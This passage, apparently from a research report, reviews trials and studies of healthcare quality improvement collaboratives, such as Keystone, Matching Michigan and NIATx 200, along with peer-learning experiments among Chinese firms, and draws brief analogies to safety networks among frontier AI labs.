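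Infections are rare enough in any one unit that chance can produce swings like this. Speroff and colleagues pooled about 60 hospitals, which greatly reduces this problem. But they designed the trial to detect a 50 percent fall in the collaborative group against a fall of 10 to 15 percent in the toolkit group, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Before the trial began, 45 percent of the hospitals already had programmes against bloodstream infections and 62 percent had programmes against pneumonia.

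### Practices with room to improve

A network of intensive care units in Ontario produced better evidence on what staff did, because the units collected data on their practices every day. *An innovative telemedicine knowledge translation program to improve quality of care* (Scales, Dainty and colleagues, 2009) describes the plan to promote six well-supported practices, including preventing blood clots and ventilator pneumonia. The trial took place in 15 community hospitals, which treat most critically ill patients but often have little money for improvement work. Staff met by videoconference, heard from experts and received feedback on their own performance.

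The trial randomly divided the units into two groups, and every four months each group took up a different practice, so no hospital went without help. While one group worked on preventing pneumonia, for example, it served as the control for whatever the other group was working on.

Across all six practices, units working on a practice improved more than control units. The summary ratio of odds ratios was 2.79, with an interval from 1.00 to 7.74, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Two practices accounted for most of the progress. In the units targeting them, staff kept patients propped up, which helps prevent pneumonia, on 90 percent of patient days, up from 50 percent, and took full precautions during 70 percent of catheter insertions, up from 10.6 percent. Staff already followed most of the other practices at the start, and their use of those practices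 changed little.

The control units started out better at both of the successful practices, so they had less room to improve, which may exaggerate the network's effect. The design could also understate the effect. If regular feedback made a unit more careful in general, it would also improve at practices it wasn't supposed to be working on, and the comparison would subtract that improvement. The main results cover only what the units did, so they don't show whether patients fared any better.

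Stroke 90:10, a trial reported in 2014, tested a collaborative of hospitals in north-west England and found modest gains in the delivery of recommended stroke care. EPOCH, reported in 2019, was a stepped-wedge trial of a programme to improve emergency abdominal surgery in National Health Service hospitals. Patients' 90-day survival was no better after their hospitals joined. EPOCH concluded that future programmes should give teams the time and resources to do the work.

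### Calls, meetings and coaching

None of these trials separates the effect of contact between peers from that of the rest of the package. NIATx 200 (Network for the Improvement of Addiction Treatment), a trial in American clinics that treat alcohol and drug addiction, tested parts of the package separately. According to the trial's protocol, *Disseminating quality improvement*, the main question was which form of help would do most to shorten waiting times, bring in patients and keep them in treatment.

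The investigators randomly assigned 201 clinics in Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Oregon and Washington to one of four arms, which *Influence of participation in a quality improvement collaborative on staff perceptions* (Ford and Gilson, 2021) describes. In the first arm, teams from several clinics joined a monthly one-hour group call to get advice from one another. In the second, they attended three face-to-face learning sessions, led by faculty and held about six months apart. Each clinic in the third arm had a coach who visited for four hours and then spoke with that clinic alone once a month. Clinics in the fourth arm received the group calls, the learning sessions and the coaching.

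| Arm | Clinics | Hours of contact offered | Fall in average waiting time | Rise in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group calls | 49 | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Learning sessions | 54 | 34.5 | 3.5 days | No significant change |
| Coaching | 50 | 22 | 4.6 days | 19.5% |
| All three | 48 | 74.5 | 4.7 days | 8.9% |

Coaching did about as well as the full package and cost much less, an estimated $2,878 per clinic compared with $7,930. Those figures exclude the clinics' own spending, which the investigators had no budget to measure. Counting staff time would probably favour coaching even more, since the full package took up to three times as many contact hours. None of the arms significantly improved retention, the share of patients who stayed from their first treatment session to their fourth.

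This is evidence against the idea that peers who talk to one another will improve without further help. Group calls were the purest form of peer exchange in the trial, and they produced no measurable improvement. Waits fell with learning sessions, which combined peer exchange with expert teaching, but Ford and Gilson report that only coaching and the full package did significantly better than group calls.

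The trial does not firmly rule out a benefit from group calls. Beard, Dienes and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the results in *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research*. They reported that waiting time fell by 4.86 days with coaching and rose by 0.24 days with group calls. The standard errors they list imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1.0 to 8.7 days' improvement for coaching, and from 3.9 days' improvement to 4.4 days' worsening for group calls.

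Beard and colleagues then computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If earlier research suggested that group calls would bring an improvement of about 10.6 days, the data were five times more likely under no effect. If the expected improvement was about 5 days, the factor was 0.4, which is inconclusive by the usual standard. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. They reached an even stronger conclusion about group calls and retention, but it deserves less trust because they seem to have compared a result expressed as a proportion with an expectation in percentage points.

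NIATx 200 gave every arm some help, so it cannot measure the effect of a collaborative against no help. But if waits had been falling everywhere, they should also have fallen in the clinics that received only group calls. They didn't, so coaching probably caused most of the improvement in the coaching arm.

The comparison is also a limited test of demonstration, because participants on a group call hear about a practice but cannot watch anyone carry it out. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a site visit might achieve. Long waits are largely an administrative problem, and a coach who walks through a clinic's admission process may find the cause in an afternoon. Peers may have more to offer when the practice is a skill that people learn by watching.

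Other research has done little to settle which components of a collaborative matter. *Learning Collaboratives*, a review of the method in mental health and addiction care, leaves the question as open as Nadeem and colleagues did. *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care* (2026), a trial in 20 mental health clinics for young people, offers a hint that pressure and support inside an organization matter. All the clinics received technical training in a digital system for tracking patients' progress, and 11 also took part in a programme for their leaders. After three months, the clinics with the leadership programme were using the system with more patients than the others. The programme was not a peer network, so its success fits the idea that much of a collaborative's effect comes from things other than peers.

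Improvements also have to last after the programme ends. *Factors influencing the long-term sustainment of quality improvements* draws on interviews with staff from 33 agencies that had taken part in NIATx 200. Staff at 13 agencies said they had kept up their improvements, and staff at the other 20 said they had kept up few or none. Measured waiting times from about three years on were available for 20 of the 33 agencies, and they matched the staff's account at 16.

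### Certification without peers

The SafeCare programme in Tanzania shows how much an outside assessor can achieve with little contact between peers. King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, randomly assigned 237 private and church-run health facilities to two groups. An assessor scored each facility from 0 to 100 on 170 standards, ranging from management to medicines, and gave it a level from one to five. The 119 control facilities received a simple report. The other 118 received an improvement plan, visits from a mentor, training courses and the chance to apply for a loan, with the aim of reaching a higher level at the next assessment.

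At least 18 months later, the researchers measured what staff did in two ways that the facilities could not easily prepare for. Observers recorded 29,608 moments when a patient or health worker risked infection, such as when blood was drawn, and noted whether staff took the right precaution. Fieldworkers also posed as patients with asthma, tuberculosis, a fever or a respiratory infection and recorded the care they received.

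| Result | SafeCare | Control | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programme's standards | – | – | +4.4 points (0.9 to 7.7) |
| Correct infection precautions | 56.9% | 54.7% | +2.2 points (−0.2 to 4.7) |
| Correct care of undercover patients | 27.0% | 29.2% | −2.8 points (−8.6 to 3.1) |

The facilities became slightly better at meeting the standards, but the researchers detected no improvement in patient care. Even the small rise in the score may overstate the programme's effect, because the organizations running SafeCare did the scoring and knew by then which facilities they had helped. King and colleagues suggest reasons for the failure, including too little mentoring, a weak link between the standards and the care of individual patients, and too few financial or regulatory incentives to improve.

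The trial by King and colleagues is most useful as a warning about measurement. If they had relied on the programme's own score, they would have reported a success. Scores that outsiders give AI companies for their published safety policies have the same weakness. The trial does not show that peers are more effective than assessors, because it did not test a peer network and the Tanzanian facilities had far fewer resources than a North American intensive care unit.

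### How often such trials succeed

Horbar and colleagues observed an unusually large improvement in surfactant treatment. They cite a review in which programmes combining educational materials, meetings and feedback improved care by a median of 3 percentage points, less than a tenth of their own result.

Hill, Stephani and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of continuous quality improvement for developing professional practice*, reviewed 28 randomized trials that compared continuous quality improvement with some alternative. Continuous quality improvement means repeated cycles of measuring, changing and measuring again. It is the main method of most collaboratives, but a hospital can also do it alone, so the review covers more than networks.

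Of the 24 trials that measured what clinicians did, 13 found no significant benefit on any measure, and 7 found one on at least half of their measures. Benefits to patients were less common. Of the 17 trials that measured patient outcomes, 11 found no significant benefit, and 3 found one on at least half of their measures. Only two of the 28 trials had a low risk of bias on most criteria. Neither showed a benefit to patients, though one showed better clinical practice.

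Counting significant results is crude because it treats a small trial that narrowly missed significance the same as a large one that found nothing. Horbar and colleagues' calculation shows how easily trials could miss a real benefit to patients. But trials that measure many outcomes will also find some benefits by chance. Hill and colleagues judged the trials too different to average. They add that many hospitals now routinely use feedback, training and team meetings, so the control groups in recent trials may be receiving part of the treatment.

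In the review, six of the 15 trials in which leaders discussed the changes at team meetings found better practice on at least half of their measures, compared with none of the three in which leaders attended but it was unclear whether they discussed the changes. With so few trials, this is weak evidence at best that such discussion helps.

### Did poor delivery cause the failures?

Supporters of collaboratives can reply that a trial doesn't fairly test a programme that nobody carried out properly. Whether this objection holds depends on the trial, and several of the investigators collected relevant figures.

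In the surfactant trial, 56 of the 57 invited teams came to the workshop, and their hospitals changed their practices. A failure to deliver the programme therefore does not explain why deaths did not clearly fall.

The objection has more force against the American infection trial. Speroff and colleagues found that the collaborative hospitals took part in 57 percent of the online seminars and the toolkit hospitals in 39 percent. Participation in seminars on clinical topics was similar, at 64 and 56 percent. The main difference was in seminars on data and methods, at 50 and 22 percent. The two groups had thus learned much the same medicine, which helps explain why their infection rates stayed close. It does not explain why infections fell in neither group, when most of the units that answered the survey reported carrying out all the recommended measures. Either the units overstated what they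 did, or the measures helped less in these hospitals than their promoters expected, or eighteen months was too short to show an effect.

The record for NIATx 200 is incomplete. Staff logged how many hours each clinic took part, and the totals in Ford and Gilson's analysis ranged from zero to 64, out of the 74.5 offered in the full package. Employees of clinics that took part for more hours were more confident that the changes would last. Participation may have helped, or keener clinics may have attended more often. *Using NIATx strategies to implement integrated services in routine care*, a later protocol, points out that nobody assessed how faithfully the trial's staff delivered each component or how much delivery varied. The quality of the help is therefore unknown, and coaching may have done better partly because the coaches were good.

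King and colleagues had planned at least five mentoring visits and two training sessions per facility, and they list insufficient intensity among the likely reasons for SafeCare's failure. Contamination of the control group was minor, since seven control facilities attended some training but none received mentoring. In many other trials, readers can't check whether the intervention was intense enough. Twelve of the 28 trials in Hill and colleagues' review don't report how often the teams met.

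Poor delivery is also part of what a trial of a voluntary network should measure. Suppose a collaborative improves practice by 20 percentage points in organizations that attend regularly and has no effect on the rest. If half the members attend regularly, the average gain is 10 points. The 20-point gain is useful to an organizer who wants to know what the method can achieve at its best, but someone deciding whether to rely on a new network should expect a gain nearer 10 points, unless there is reason to think its members will be more diligent than hospitals were.

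### Volunteers who are not rivals

Random assignment makes these trials good evidence about causes, but only for organizations that agreed to take part. Of the 178 hospitals eligible for the surfactant trial, 64 did not enrol. Horbar and colleagues found that these hospitals had similar characteristics to those that enrolled, and concluded that the results would probably apply to other neonatal units. Speroff and colleagues likewise found no administrative differences between their 60 hospitals and 113 others in the same chain that did not participate. But it is hard to tell from characteristics such as size and teaching status whether a hospital's staff want to change. A hospital that declines an invitation from its own head office may lack the time and interest that a collaborative requires.

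None of these trials compelled anyone to take part, so they can't show whether laggards that refuse to join would improve under compulsion.

None of the trials varied how much the participants competed, either. The hospitals in Speroff and colleagues' trial had a single owner, which could order them to cooperate and would gain if they did. The Ontario hospitals worked within one public health system. The neonatal units were spread across North America, and few families choose between intensive care units that far apart. Their teams were also discussing published evidence about surfactant, a drug that any hospital could buy, so a unit had no reason to keep secret how it got the drug to babies sooner.

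## Before-and-after studies of hospital collaboratives and the reviews that pool the evidence

The most influential study of a hospital collaborative evaluated Michigan's Keystone project and was not randomized. Michigan's hospital association and researchers from Johns Hopkins University launched the project in October 2003 and invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join. Its best-known target was catheter infections, which Speroff and colleagues' collaborative also tried to prevent.

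### The Keystone project

Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. They joined a conference call every two weeks, received coaching from the research staff and met teams from across the state twice a year. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) lists the five practices the project promoted: washing hands, using full sterile barriers when inserting a catheter, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing unnecessary catheters. Units kept the supplies on one cart and worked through a checklist. Staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The teams also received regular figures on their own infections.

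Part of the change did not depend on peer hospitals. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The organizers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it and 43 had it on their catheter carts.

The results covered 103 units, which had 85 percent of Michigan's intensive care beds. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the reduction was 66 percent in a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and teaching status. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Because the units were small, the median could be zero while infections continued. The median unit recorded 511 catheter days in its baseline quarter. At a rate of 1.4 per 1,000, a unit of that size would average 0.7 infections a quarter and by chance would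 record none in about half of all quarters.

Keystone had no comparison group. Every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date, so the investigators could not randomly assign participation or start dates. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they began the programme immediately. Among the 53 units with continuous data, the estimated fall was even larger, at 85 percent, so the missing baselines probably don't explain the result. Pronovost and colleagues argue that seasonal swings don't explain it either, because units started at different times. They also point out that rates kept falling the longer a unit took part, but a background trend would produce the same pattern.

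The bloodstream infections that Keystone targeted were already falling before the project began. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 20 years of data in which they fell steeply from 1990 onward. It also cites two later studies that support Keystone. In the first, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The second was a cluster randomized trial outside the original project, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. Keystone therefore probably did prevent infections, but nobody knows how much of the two-thirds reduction was due to the programme.

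Other health systems wanted to copy Keystone, which had covered nearly a whole state without expensive technology or extra intensive care staff and had a result that could be stated in one sentence. Wiki Journal Club's *Keystone ICU Project* lists American and Asia-Pacific infection guidelines that reflect its findings. Some commentators credited the checklist. Dixon-Woods and colleagues prefer a fuller explanation, which Dixon-Woods had developed after the project with members of the Keystone team and other researchers. They argue that frequent contact created a close community of units that wanted to keep up with one another, infection figures made poor performance hard to ignore, and the organizers relied on persuasion but occasionally threatened laggards with sanctions. If this explanation is right, Keystone is good evidence for peer networks. However, it is a plausible reconstruction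 that researchers cannot verify, because nobody observed the units closely at the time.

### England's attempt to match Michigan

In 2008 a British government review announced a national programme modelled on what it called the "remarkably successful Michigan initiative". The programme, Matching Michigan, was run by a government body, the National Patient Safety Agency, from April 2009 to March 2011. It enrolled more than 200 intensive care units, nearly every unit in England, which joined in four groups at different times.

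The first group of adult units reported 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days. By the end, the rate across all adult units was 1.48, or 60 percent lower. This brought England almost exactly to Michigan's final figure, so the programme had worked by the standard that made Keystone famous.

The staggered start allowed a comparison that Keystone lacked. Each new group entered with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training. Units waiting to join improved as fast as units already in the programme. Infections acquired before patients reached intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same pace. Rates did not fall any faster after a unit's staff attended the training on preventing infections.

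Most of this fall looks like part of a wider trend. The English health department had been promoting packages of catheter practices since 2007, inspectors had new powers over infection control, and some hospitals' income depended on showing that they complied. However, the units waiting to join could learn about the programme's methods before their turn came, which made them an imperfect control group. This spillover could hide a real effect among the intensive care units, but it explains the fall elsewhere in the hospital less convincingly. The programme may have reinforced a trend already under way, but its evaluators could not detect how much it added.

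### Why units responded differently

Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 of the participating units and two that had stayed out, observing for about 910 hours and interviewing 98 staff. They classified the participating units by how much of their behaviour staff attributed to the programme. In one unit, staff believed the programme had transformed their care. In five, they thought it had strengthened efforts already under way, and in the other 11 they gave it little credit beyond, in most cases, a new system for counting infections.

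In the transformed unit, earlier attempts at improvement had failed. Counting infections revealed a rate much higher than anyone there had suspected. A determined senior doctor then built an alliance of doctors and nurses. He had nurses watch him and his senior colleagues insert catheters and interrupt if they made a mistake, so junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. In the five units where the programme helped existing efforts, local leaders used it to get resources or to overrule reluctant colleagues. One nurse called it "merely a hook" for changes she and her colleagues already wanted.

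Staff in the other 11 units often believed they had already solved the problem. One doctor found hardly anything new in the recommendations apart from wearing a hat. In another unit, someone crossed out the programme's title on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some of these units did follow good practice. In others, doctors dismissed high infection figures as bad data, or accepted low figures that were too unreliable to trust.

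Frontier labs in a network could react the same way. Companies with a published safety framework may feel they already do what the network recommends, but the framework alone won't show whether they are right. In the English units, nearly everyone knew the official catheter practices and most staff followed them. But only eight of the 17 participating units understood that the checklist was meant for use during the procedure, and only two consistently used it that way.

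The English teams also had much less contact with each other than the Michigan teams did. Keystone's teams all met every six months for up to two days. Each English group had two training events of a day or less and did not meet again, and the organizers gave up on conference calls because few people joined. Staff in most units assumed their own practices were normal and had little chance to find out otherwise. Matching Michigan was therefore a weak test of what a close network can do, though it was a reasonable test of what happens when a government agency copies a network's materials without recreating the relationships.

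The ethnographers visited each unit only briefly, did not formally audit practices, and could have missed later changes. One of the study's four authors was also the programme's senior clinical lead.

### Programmes with separate control groups

Two other evaluations compared members with organizations that did not take part. Landon, Wilson, McInnes and colleagues (2004) studied almost 10,000 patients in the collaborative for HIV clinics that Chen and colleagues use as an example. Control of the virus improved more among members, but the difference could have been due to chance. Rates of recommended screening tests and preventive treatment did not differ between the groups either.

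The collaborative had some effect on how the clinics worked. In McInnes, Landon and Wilson's *The impact of a quality improvement program on systems, processes, and structures* (2007), 79 percent of directors of member clinics said they compared their data with other clinics, against 54 percent of directors elsewhere. Member clinics also tended to score higher across 54 measures of organization, though the changes were modest. The collaborative got clinics to compare results, as a network is supposed to, but there was no detectable improvement in care.

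The second evaluation concerned the Safer Patients Initiative, the first major British programme on patient safety. The first phase involved four hospitals, and *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (Benning and colleagues, 2011) found an added improvement in one type of clinical care, the monitoring of vital signs. A second phase involved nine English hospitals, which *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared with nine matched hospitals outside the programme.

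The participating and control hospitals both improved in many ways, and to a similar degree. Staff in both groups used far more soap and alcohol hand rub, and infections with two dangerous bacteria, *Clostridium difficile* and MRSA, fell sharply. Monitoring of vital signs also improved in both groups, with no significant difference this time. The control hospitals did slightly better on one score from the staff survey.

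The figures for pneumonia are less clear. Doctors are supposed to score how severe each case is. The share of patients with a score rose from 2.0 to 41.7 percent in participating hospitals and from 1.9 to 21.4 percent in control hospitals, so about half of the gain occurred without the programme. The remaining 20 points could be chance, since each figure is based on only 50 to 60 patients, or a substantial effect that the study was too small to confirm.

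The mortality results show that a control group can mislead as well as inform. Among the high-risk patients whose records the researchers reviewed, mortality fell from 10.3 to 6.1 percent in the participating hospitals and rose from 17.3 to 21.4 percent in the others, a statistically significant divergence. Yet reviewers judged fewer than 8 percent of all deaths avoidable. Preventing every avoidable death in the participating hospitals would have lowered mortality by about 0.8 percentage points (0.08 × 10.3), a fifth of the observed drop, so the patients themselves probably differed. Benning and colleagues did not credit the programme with the fall in mortality, and they warned that their overall conclusion might have been different without control hospitals studied over the same period.

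### A virtual collaborative with 15 new projects

Many studies are much less protected against error. *Improving Safety through a Virtual Learning Collaborative* (Durney, Catalano and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in the paediatrics department of Boston Children's Hospital. Seventy doctors, nurses and improvement specialists enrolled. Over 13 months, they attended up to four two-hour video sessions on recognizing and preventing harm. All 15 of the department's divisions began a safety project.

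That fully met the organizers' measure of success, but the measure covered only activity, and the divisions had been assigned to start projects. Ten safety projects had been under way the year before, although most divisions had none. Two example projects had encouraging results. In one, the share of a service's oral chemotherapy prescriptions that followed best practice rose from 64 to 72 percent. In the other, fewer patients needed intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward.

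The survey results are harder to trust. The share of respondents who felt "completely confident" about improving safety rose from 26 to 58 percent, but that was an increase from about ten people to about fifteen. The first survey had 39 respondents, and only 26 people, 37 percent of those enrolled, completed both of the later ones. The other 44 people enrolled may have been less enthusiastic, or just busy. Reports of serious preventable harm to inpatients fell from 1.10 to 0.71 per 1,000 bed days, but reporting was voluntary, the hospital was doing other safety work, and there was no comparison group. Durney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the fall to the collaborative.

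### What the reviews count

Reviews combine studies of very different quality, and most measure success by counting the studies that reported an effect. An early review by Schouten and colleagues (2008) found nine controlled studies, seven of which reported an effect on at least some outcomes. *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?* (Wells, Tamir, Gray and colleagues, 2018) included 64 studies: ten cluster randomized trials, 24 before-and-after studies with a control group, and 30 interrupted time series, which compare an organization's results after the programme with a projection of its own earlier trend. NIHR Evidence, a service of Britain's public health research funder, summarizes the 2018 review's results as largely positive.

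The table sets these counts beside Hill and colleagues' count of randomized trials of continuous quality improvement, which included hospitals working alone.

| Review | Studies counted | What counts as success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | 9 controlled studies | An effect on some outcomes | 78% |
| Wells and colleagues | 64 studies of several designs | Improvement on at least one main measure | 83% |
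| Wells and colleagues, stricter rule | The same 64 | Significant improvement on at least half of the main measures | 73% |
| Hill and colleagues | 24 randomized trials that measured clinicians' practice | Significant improvement on at least half of the measures | 29% |

Study design probably explains much of the gap between 73 and 29 percent. An interrupted time series can allow for a steady trend, but it can't distinguish the effect of a collaborative from that of a national campaign that starts around the same time. The two reviews also cover different programmes, so design does not explain the whole gap. Collaboratives may work better than the same methods do in a hospital on its own.

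In *The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy*, Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues (2019) estimated the size of the effects rather than counting successes. They reviewed 29 studies from 12 low- and middle-income countries, most of them in Africa. Collaboratives alone improved patients' health by a median of less than 2 percentage points. When organizers combined a collaborative with training, the median improvements were much larger, at 52 to 63 points for what health workers did and 111.6 points for patients' health.

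Improvements can exceed 100 points because, for measures that are not percentages, the review takes the percentage change since the start and subtracts the change in the comparison group. A quantity that doubles while the comparison group stays the same therefore scores 100. The figure of 111.6 is the midpoint of the lowest and highest results, 96.0 and 127.1, which suggests that it rests on only two comparisons. Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues rate the evidence as generally low or very low in quality and recommend better studies of the combination. Training probably helps where staff lack basic clinical skills, but these numbers can't be used to estimate how much.

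### How publication and choice of outcomes tilt the count

Organizers are more likely to write up a programme that went well. Suppose half of all collaboratives work, and organizers publish nine in ten successes but only one in three failures. Out of 100 collaboratives, readers will see 45 successes and about 17 failures, an apparent success rate of 73 percent. These publication rates are invented, but they show that Wells and colleagues' stricter figure could arise even if the method works only half the time.

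NIHR Evidence considers some bias of this kind likely. Nobody can count the missing studies, but there is evidence of a few. For example, eighteen neonatal units said they would join Matching Michigan, but the agency that ran it never reported their results. The problem is probably smaller for big programmes with independent evaluators than for small projects run by a single department, which has less reason to publicize a failure. The Health Foundation's summary of its own programme, *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), reports that the evaluation detected no significant added effect.

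Even if every study is published, the choice of outcomes can make an ineffective programme look successful. If a programme with no effect has ten independent measures, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement is 22 percent. Some measures are also much easier to improve than others. Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues include a collaborative on HIV care in Côte d'Ivoire with four measures. The share of patient files with complete records rose by 45 percentage points for one type of treatment and 77 for another. The share of exposed infants who had an HIV test rose by an estimated 15.5 points, and the share of patients who dropped out of treatment fell by an estimated 3.4, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The programme would pass either of Wells and colleagues' tests because two of its four measures clearly improved, though both of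 those measured only whether records were complete.

Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, add two more objections to these counts. Most studies use self-reported figures, and they generally draw their conclusions from the organizations that finished the programme. The second problem can be severe. Power, Brewster and colleagues (2016), in *Multimethod study of a large-scale programme to improve patient safety*, describe an English collaborative intended for 100 organizations. Most regions missed their recruitment targets, attendance dropped from one meeting to the next, and reporting stayed patchy until the health service began paying organizations to submit data. Only 12 organizations reported consistently throughout. Those 12 were probably better organized than the rest, so studying them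 alone would reveal little about what an average member gained.

Three quarters of studies found an improvement, but that does not mean a new collaborative has a three-quarters chance of success, even if the positive studies are right.

### Conditions for success

Zamboni and colleagues examined 32 studies to learn when collaboratives work. Success seemed more likely with skilled outside support, a team that functioned well, leaders who backed the work, and goals that matched the pressures already on the organization. The reviewers judge the evidence for all four factors weak. In several studies, for instance, better support was associated with participants' belief that care had improved, but not with measured improvement.

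Two of their findings bear on laggards. In Ethiopia, hospitals that started with poorer results improved more and participated more actively. This is encouraging, but chance would produce some of the same pattern, because a hospital that scores unusually badly one year tends to score better the next, whatever it does. McInnes and colleagues' study of HIV clinics was the only one to compare organizations that had volunteered with organizations that had to take part, and it found no difference in outcomes. One study of a programme with modest effects can't settle whether compulsion spoils a collaborative, but this one doesn't support that common view.

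Competition hindered collaboration even among hospitals. In a collaborative of Canadian intensive care units, hospitals faced pressure to centralize services, and some used the collaborative mainly to learn about potential competitors. Other hospitals feared that sharing poor results would damage their reputation, and high performers saw little to gain from joining. Zamboni and colleagues also describe free-riding and cite Carter, Ozieranski and colleagues (2014), in *How collaborative are quality improvement collaboratives*, for evidence that hospitals may make less effort when they work together. That study concerned the stroke programme in north-west England, where members belonged to the same public health service. Frontier labs have much stronger reasons to hold back. But Zamboni and colleagues found better evidence that openly comparing results can create friendly rivalry, in which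 hospitals improve to avoid being seen to lag behind.

### How long the gains last

Only eight of the 64 studies in Wells and colleagues' review kept collecting data for at least six months after the programme ended. All eight found that the improvements had lasted, but they may not be typical, because organizers whose results have already faded have little reason to keep measuring. Six months is also a short time for a practice that staff are supposed to follow indefinitely.

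Keystone again has the best-known record. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, a follow-up study by Pronovost's team, reported that the low infection rates persisted for three years. The study had no control group, and rates elsewhere were also falling, so the programme may not fully explain why they stayed low. Other programmes sustained less of their improvement. The early fall in bloodstream infections in Speroff and colleagues' trial soon reversed. When researchers later interviewed staff at NIATx 200 agencies, most of those agencies had kept up few or none of their improvements.

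Gains may last longer when the network itself continues. *What are the features of high-performing quality improvement collaboratives?* (McGowan, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes sustained improvements over a long period in Michigan's long-running collaboratives in surgery and other specialties. The researchers chose these collaboratives because they were successful, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. In England, Matching Michigan led to a national monitoring system. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that specialists formed a collaboration in 2011, as the programme ended, to build a standardized system for monitoring infections in critical care. The system has produced six years of comparable data, from 2017 to 2023, which hospitals lacked when Matching Michigan began.

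## Randomized trials of peer learning among firms and farmers

Hospitals in a collaborative seldom lose patients to one another, but small firms in the same trade and city often compete for customers. Economists have run several experiments on what such firms learn from their peers and what they withhold. The largest took place in Nanchang, China.

### A year of company visits

For *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) worked with the city's industry commission, which invited young firms to join a business association. About 5,400 expressed interest. The researchers drew 2,820 of them, with an average of 36 employees, and randomly assigned 1,500 to groups of about ten. They told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

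Each group was supposed to meet once a month for a year, and in most groups the members took turns as host. At a typical half-day meeting, the managers toured the host's firm and then talked for hours about borrowing, hiring, suppliers and management. The groups were closer to pure demonstration than a hospital collaborative is, because they had no expert faculty and no list of recommended changes. Members attended 87 percent of meetings on average. They had a small incentive to attend, because going to at least ten of the twelve meetings earned them a certificate that improved their access to some government services. Managers valued the certificate at about 0.7 percent of a year's profit, and control firms could earn it by answering the surveys.

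In the year of the meetings, members' revenue rose 8.1 percent more than the control firms' revenue. A year after the programme ended, the difference was 10.3 percent. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1 to 16 percent and 0 to 21 percent, so the meetings probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. Members' annual profit rose about 257,000 yuan more than the control firms' profit, compared with an estimated cost of 117,000 yuan per manager, most of which was the manager's own time.

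Revenue growth is weak evidence that practices spread, because a firm can grow by finding new customers at a meeting. Cai and Szeidl therefore asked managers 19 questions about how they ran their firms, such as how often they evaluated employees. Members scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than control firms. Managers who had spent a year discussing management might have learned what to say without changing their practices, so the researchers also questioned one randomly chosen worker at each of 739 firms. The workers' answers about personnel practices showed an improvement of about the same size. These answers are better evidence of implementation than the managers' reports in Speroff and colleagues' hospital trial, although they cover only practices that workers could notice.

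Competitors who meet can also use the meetings to fix prices. Cai and Szeidl doubt that this explains the growth, because firms that collude normally sell less at a higher price, whereas these firms hired more people and bought more materials. They may have taken some of the added revenue from firms outside the programme, but that would not explain the better management.

Firms did better when they had better peers. The researchers assigned firms to groups at random, so they could compare firms that got large peers with firms that got small ones, using size as a rough sign of quality. Firms whose peers were 10 percent larger sold about 1 percent more and had better management scores. A fairly lucky draw, with peers about 60 percent larger than expected, therefore raised sales by about 5 percent. The researchers found no such pattern when they grouped control firms only on paper.

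Groups of small firms from a single sector were the only type that did not generally benefit, and larger firms gained more from the programme than smaller ones. Larger firms don't necessarily have better practices, but these results give little reason to expect much from a network of developers that lag behind on safety. They suggest that a safety network needs the developers with the best practices to attend, though those developers may think they have the least to learn.

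Regular contact also built trust. The researchers invited 466 of the managers to a single meeting with managers from other groups. In a hypothetical investment game, the managers entrusted nearly four times as much money to a member of their regular group as to someone from the one-off meeting. They also did business with more people from their regular group than from the one-off meeting. After the programme, 57 percent of members said they still met someone from their group at least once a month.

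Managers had not already arranged the meetings themselves, which is odd if the meetings were worth twice their cost. Cai and Szeidl suggest that managers may have underestimated the benefits, found it hard to trust strangers, or been unwilling to do the organizing when everyone else would share the reward. A convener can solve the last two problems. Here the convener was a government department, which also chose each group's leader. The provincial authorities later extended the programme to another 5,000 firms, according to *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China*, a summary by the nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action.

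The results apply only to firms that wanted to join. Cai and Szeidl surveyed 124 firms that had not responded to the invitation and found that, on average, they had half as many employees and a third as much revenue as the firms in the study.

### What managers keep from competitors

Halfway through the programme, Cai and Szeidl directly tested whether rivalry limits what managers tell one another. They told some managers about a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000), which a competitor could use to expand. Separately, they told some managers about a personal savings product that paid almost 7 percent a year when similar products paid 4 or 5. For each product, they informed nobody in some groups, half the members in others and 80 percent in the rest. They then checked whether the uninformed managers applied.

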